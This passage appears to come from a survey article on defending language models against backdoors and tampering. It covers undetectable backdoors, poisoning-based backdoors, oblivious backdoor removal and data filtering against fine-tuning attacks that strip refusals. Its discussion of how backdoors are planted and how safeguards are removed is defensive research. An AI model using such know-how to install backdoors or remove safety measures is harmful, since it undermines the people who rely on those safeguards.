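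The paper proves that the signature backdoors, which do not withstand inspection, are persistent. It leaves open whether the backdoors that do withstand inspection are persistent too. Both constructions concern classifiers, and an ordinary adapter on a public hub is unlikely to contain such an elaborate backdoor. Even so, the result rules out a general guarantee for any repair that begins by deciding whether a model is malicious, because a clean scan does not prove that the model is safe.

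Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also discuss verified training, in which the trainer proves that the model came from an agreed procedure run with random numbers the trainer did not choose. A hub could in principle require such a proof with every adapter, but producing one takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also helps only when the user specifies the training, and people usually download an adapter because they want the publisher's choice of data and method.

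#### Backdoors learned from poisoned labels

Attackers face limits too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The attacker labels a set of inputs using a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, then trains the model on them.

If training on m labelled examples produces a model that misbehaves only on triggers, that model can serve as a test for triggers. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good test. A trigger rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to install. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

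Kaneko confirmed the pattern on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the key was simple, but neither was better than chance when the key was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and finding those may be the hardest part. It covers only recovering the rule, not removing the behaviour, but a repairer who has recovered the rule can generate the triggered prompts that tools such as NEEDLE need. The result is most useful when an attacker has slipped data into somebody else's training set. The theorem excludes the case of a malicious publisher who controls the finished weights and can write a backdoor into them directly.

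### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. If x + y is one of those inputs, running the program again won't help. The user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The three additions are all correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

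They apply this to a model that predicts a number from n input values, where the true relationship is close to linear. An attacker has corrupted the model's answer at a chosen point x*. The defender draws two random points on a straight line with x*, each of which, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. Since the model is accurate almost everywhere, its answers at both points are probably accurate. The defender extends the line through these answers to estimate the correct answer at x*, repeats the process several times and takes the median of the estimates.

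Randomised smoothing, which is more familiar, queries the model at points near x*. It fails against a backdoor because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x* without noticeably affecting average accuracy. The attacker can't corrupt points drawn from the whole input space without a noticeable effect.

The guarantee holds for every x*, including one the attacker selected. The defender's answer falls within a tolerance δ of a fixed honest answer, except with negligible probability. The method needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear model from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

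This method can magnify errors in the model's answers. If the two random points lie 9 and 10 units from x* and the model's answers there are a and b, the estimate is 10a − 9b, so an error of 0.1 in each answer can become an error of 1.9. In general, the error grows in proportion to n, the number of input values. The theorem therefore requires the suspect model to be accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs, which is a twenty-thousandth of the tolerance δ when n is 1,000. A refined version improves on this when the noise in the true data is harmless. For polynomials of degree d, the error grows by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is 16 million for 1,000 input values and degree 2.

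#### Keeping only what the facts determine

Another of their methods produces a complete clean model for yes-or-no functions that consist of a limited number of strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then measures the strength of each on trusted data. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to the same list of patterns, so the result is almost independent of what the attacker did.

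This avoids the trade-off between safety and skill. Going back to θ₀ is safe because the result doesn't depend on the publisher. The clean model here is safe for nearly the same reason, yet it keeps the skill because the skill depends on facts about the task, not on the publisher. A repairer gets the same result by retraining a trusted base on trusted data. Anyone with the data can always do this, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues accept that a repair is worth having only if it takes fewer resources than retraining.

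If the correct answers follow no pattern, removing backdoors provably takes about as many examples and queries as learning from scratch. The security of the repair therefore depends on an assumption about the task. The suspect model only has to be accurate, which the defender can check on a small sample.

Language models are a long way from meeting these conditions. Nobody has shown that the right response to a request is close to a linear function, a polynomial or a short list of patterns, and real prompts aren't uniformly distributed. The model must also be right on almost all inputs. An adapter that makes the model answer most harmful requests breaks that condition on the requests that matter, so the results apply to rare hidden behaviour and not to a general loss of refusal. The version for linear functions also wraps the model while it runs, so it protects only people who keep the wrapper.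 Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and suggest looking for broader families of tasks and using the model's weights, which their methods ignore.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to strip because the model still has the knowledge they were meant to withhold. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from acquiring that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on data without the documents they had identified as related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter version deleted everything flagged, between 8% and 9% of all documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and scores on unrelated benchmarks did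 not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

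This is much better than anything the durable safeguards achieved, but each attack run still took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could continue for longer or collect more text. The experiments also measured knowledge through multiple-choice and completion questions, on models not trained as chat assistants, so they don't show how such a model would respond to actual requests for help.

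The main weakness of filtering is that the prompt can supply the knowledge the model lacks. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, and the two defences together did better than either alone against several other attacks. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. They also taught models false information about the subject, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

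Training data has to be filtered before a model is trained, so filtering can't repair a finished model. It does affect how much restoring the trusted base model achieves. If the original model never had the dangerous knowledge, someone who strips its refusals gains less, and an adapter has to supply the knowledge itself. The attacks included LoRA training, so the results give some idea of how hard adding knowledge this way is. Filtering offers little protection against harms that need no special knowledge, such as threats or fraudulent messages, because any model that writes well can produce them.

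O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on a private server could leave sensitive material out of the model and keep it in a separate database, which the model would consult only for trusted users. The company could then withdraw access at any time, which nobody can do with knowledge stored in public weights.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that removing information from a model does not guarantee that it resists tampering. No guarantee for public weights can be absolute, because anyone with the file can replace every number in it with the weights of another model of the same shape. A developer could at most prove that, for a stated class of attacks, making this particular model harmful takes at least a certain amount of resources.
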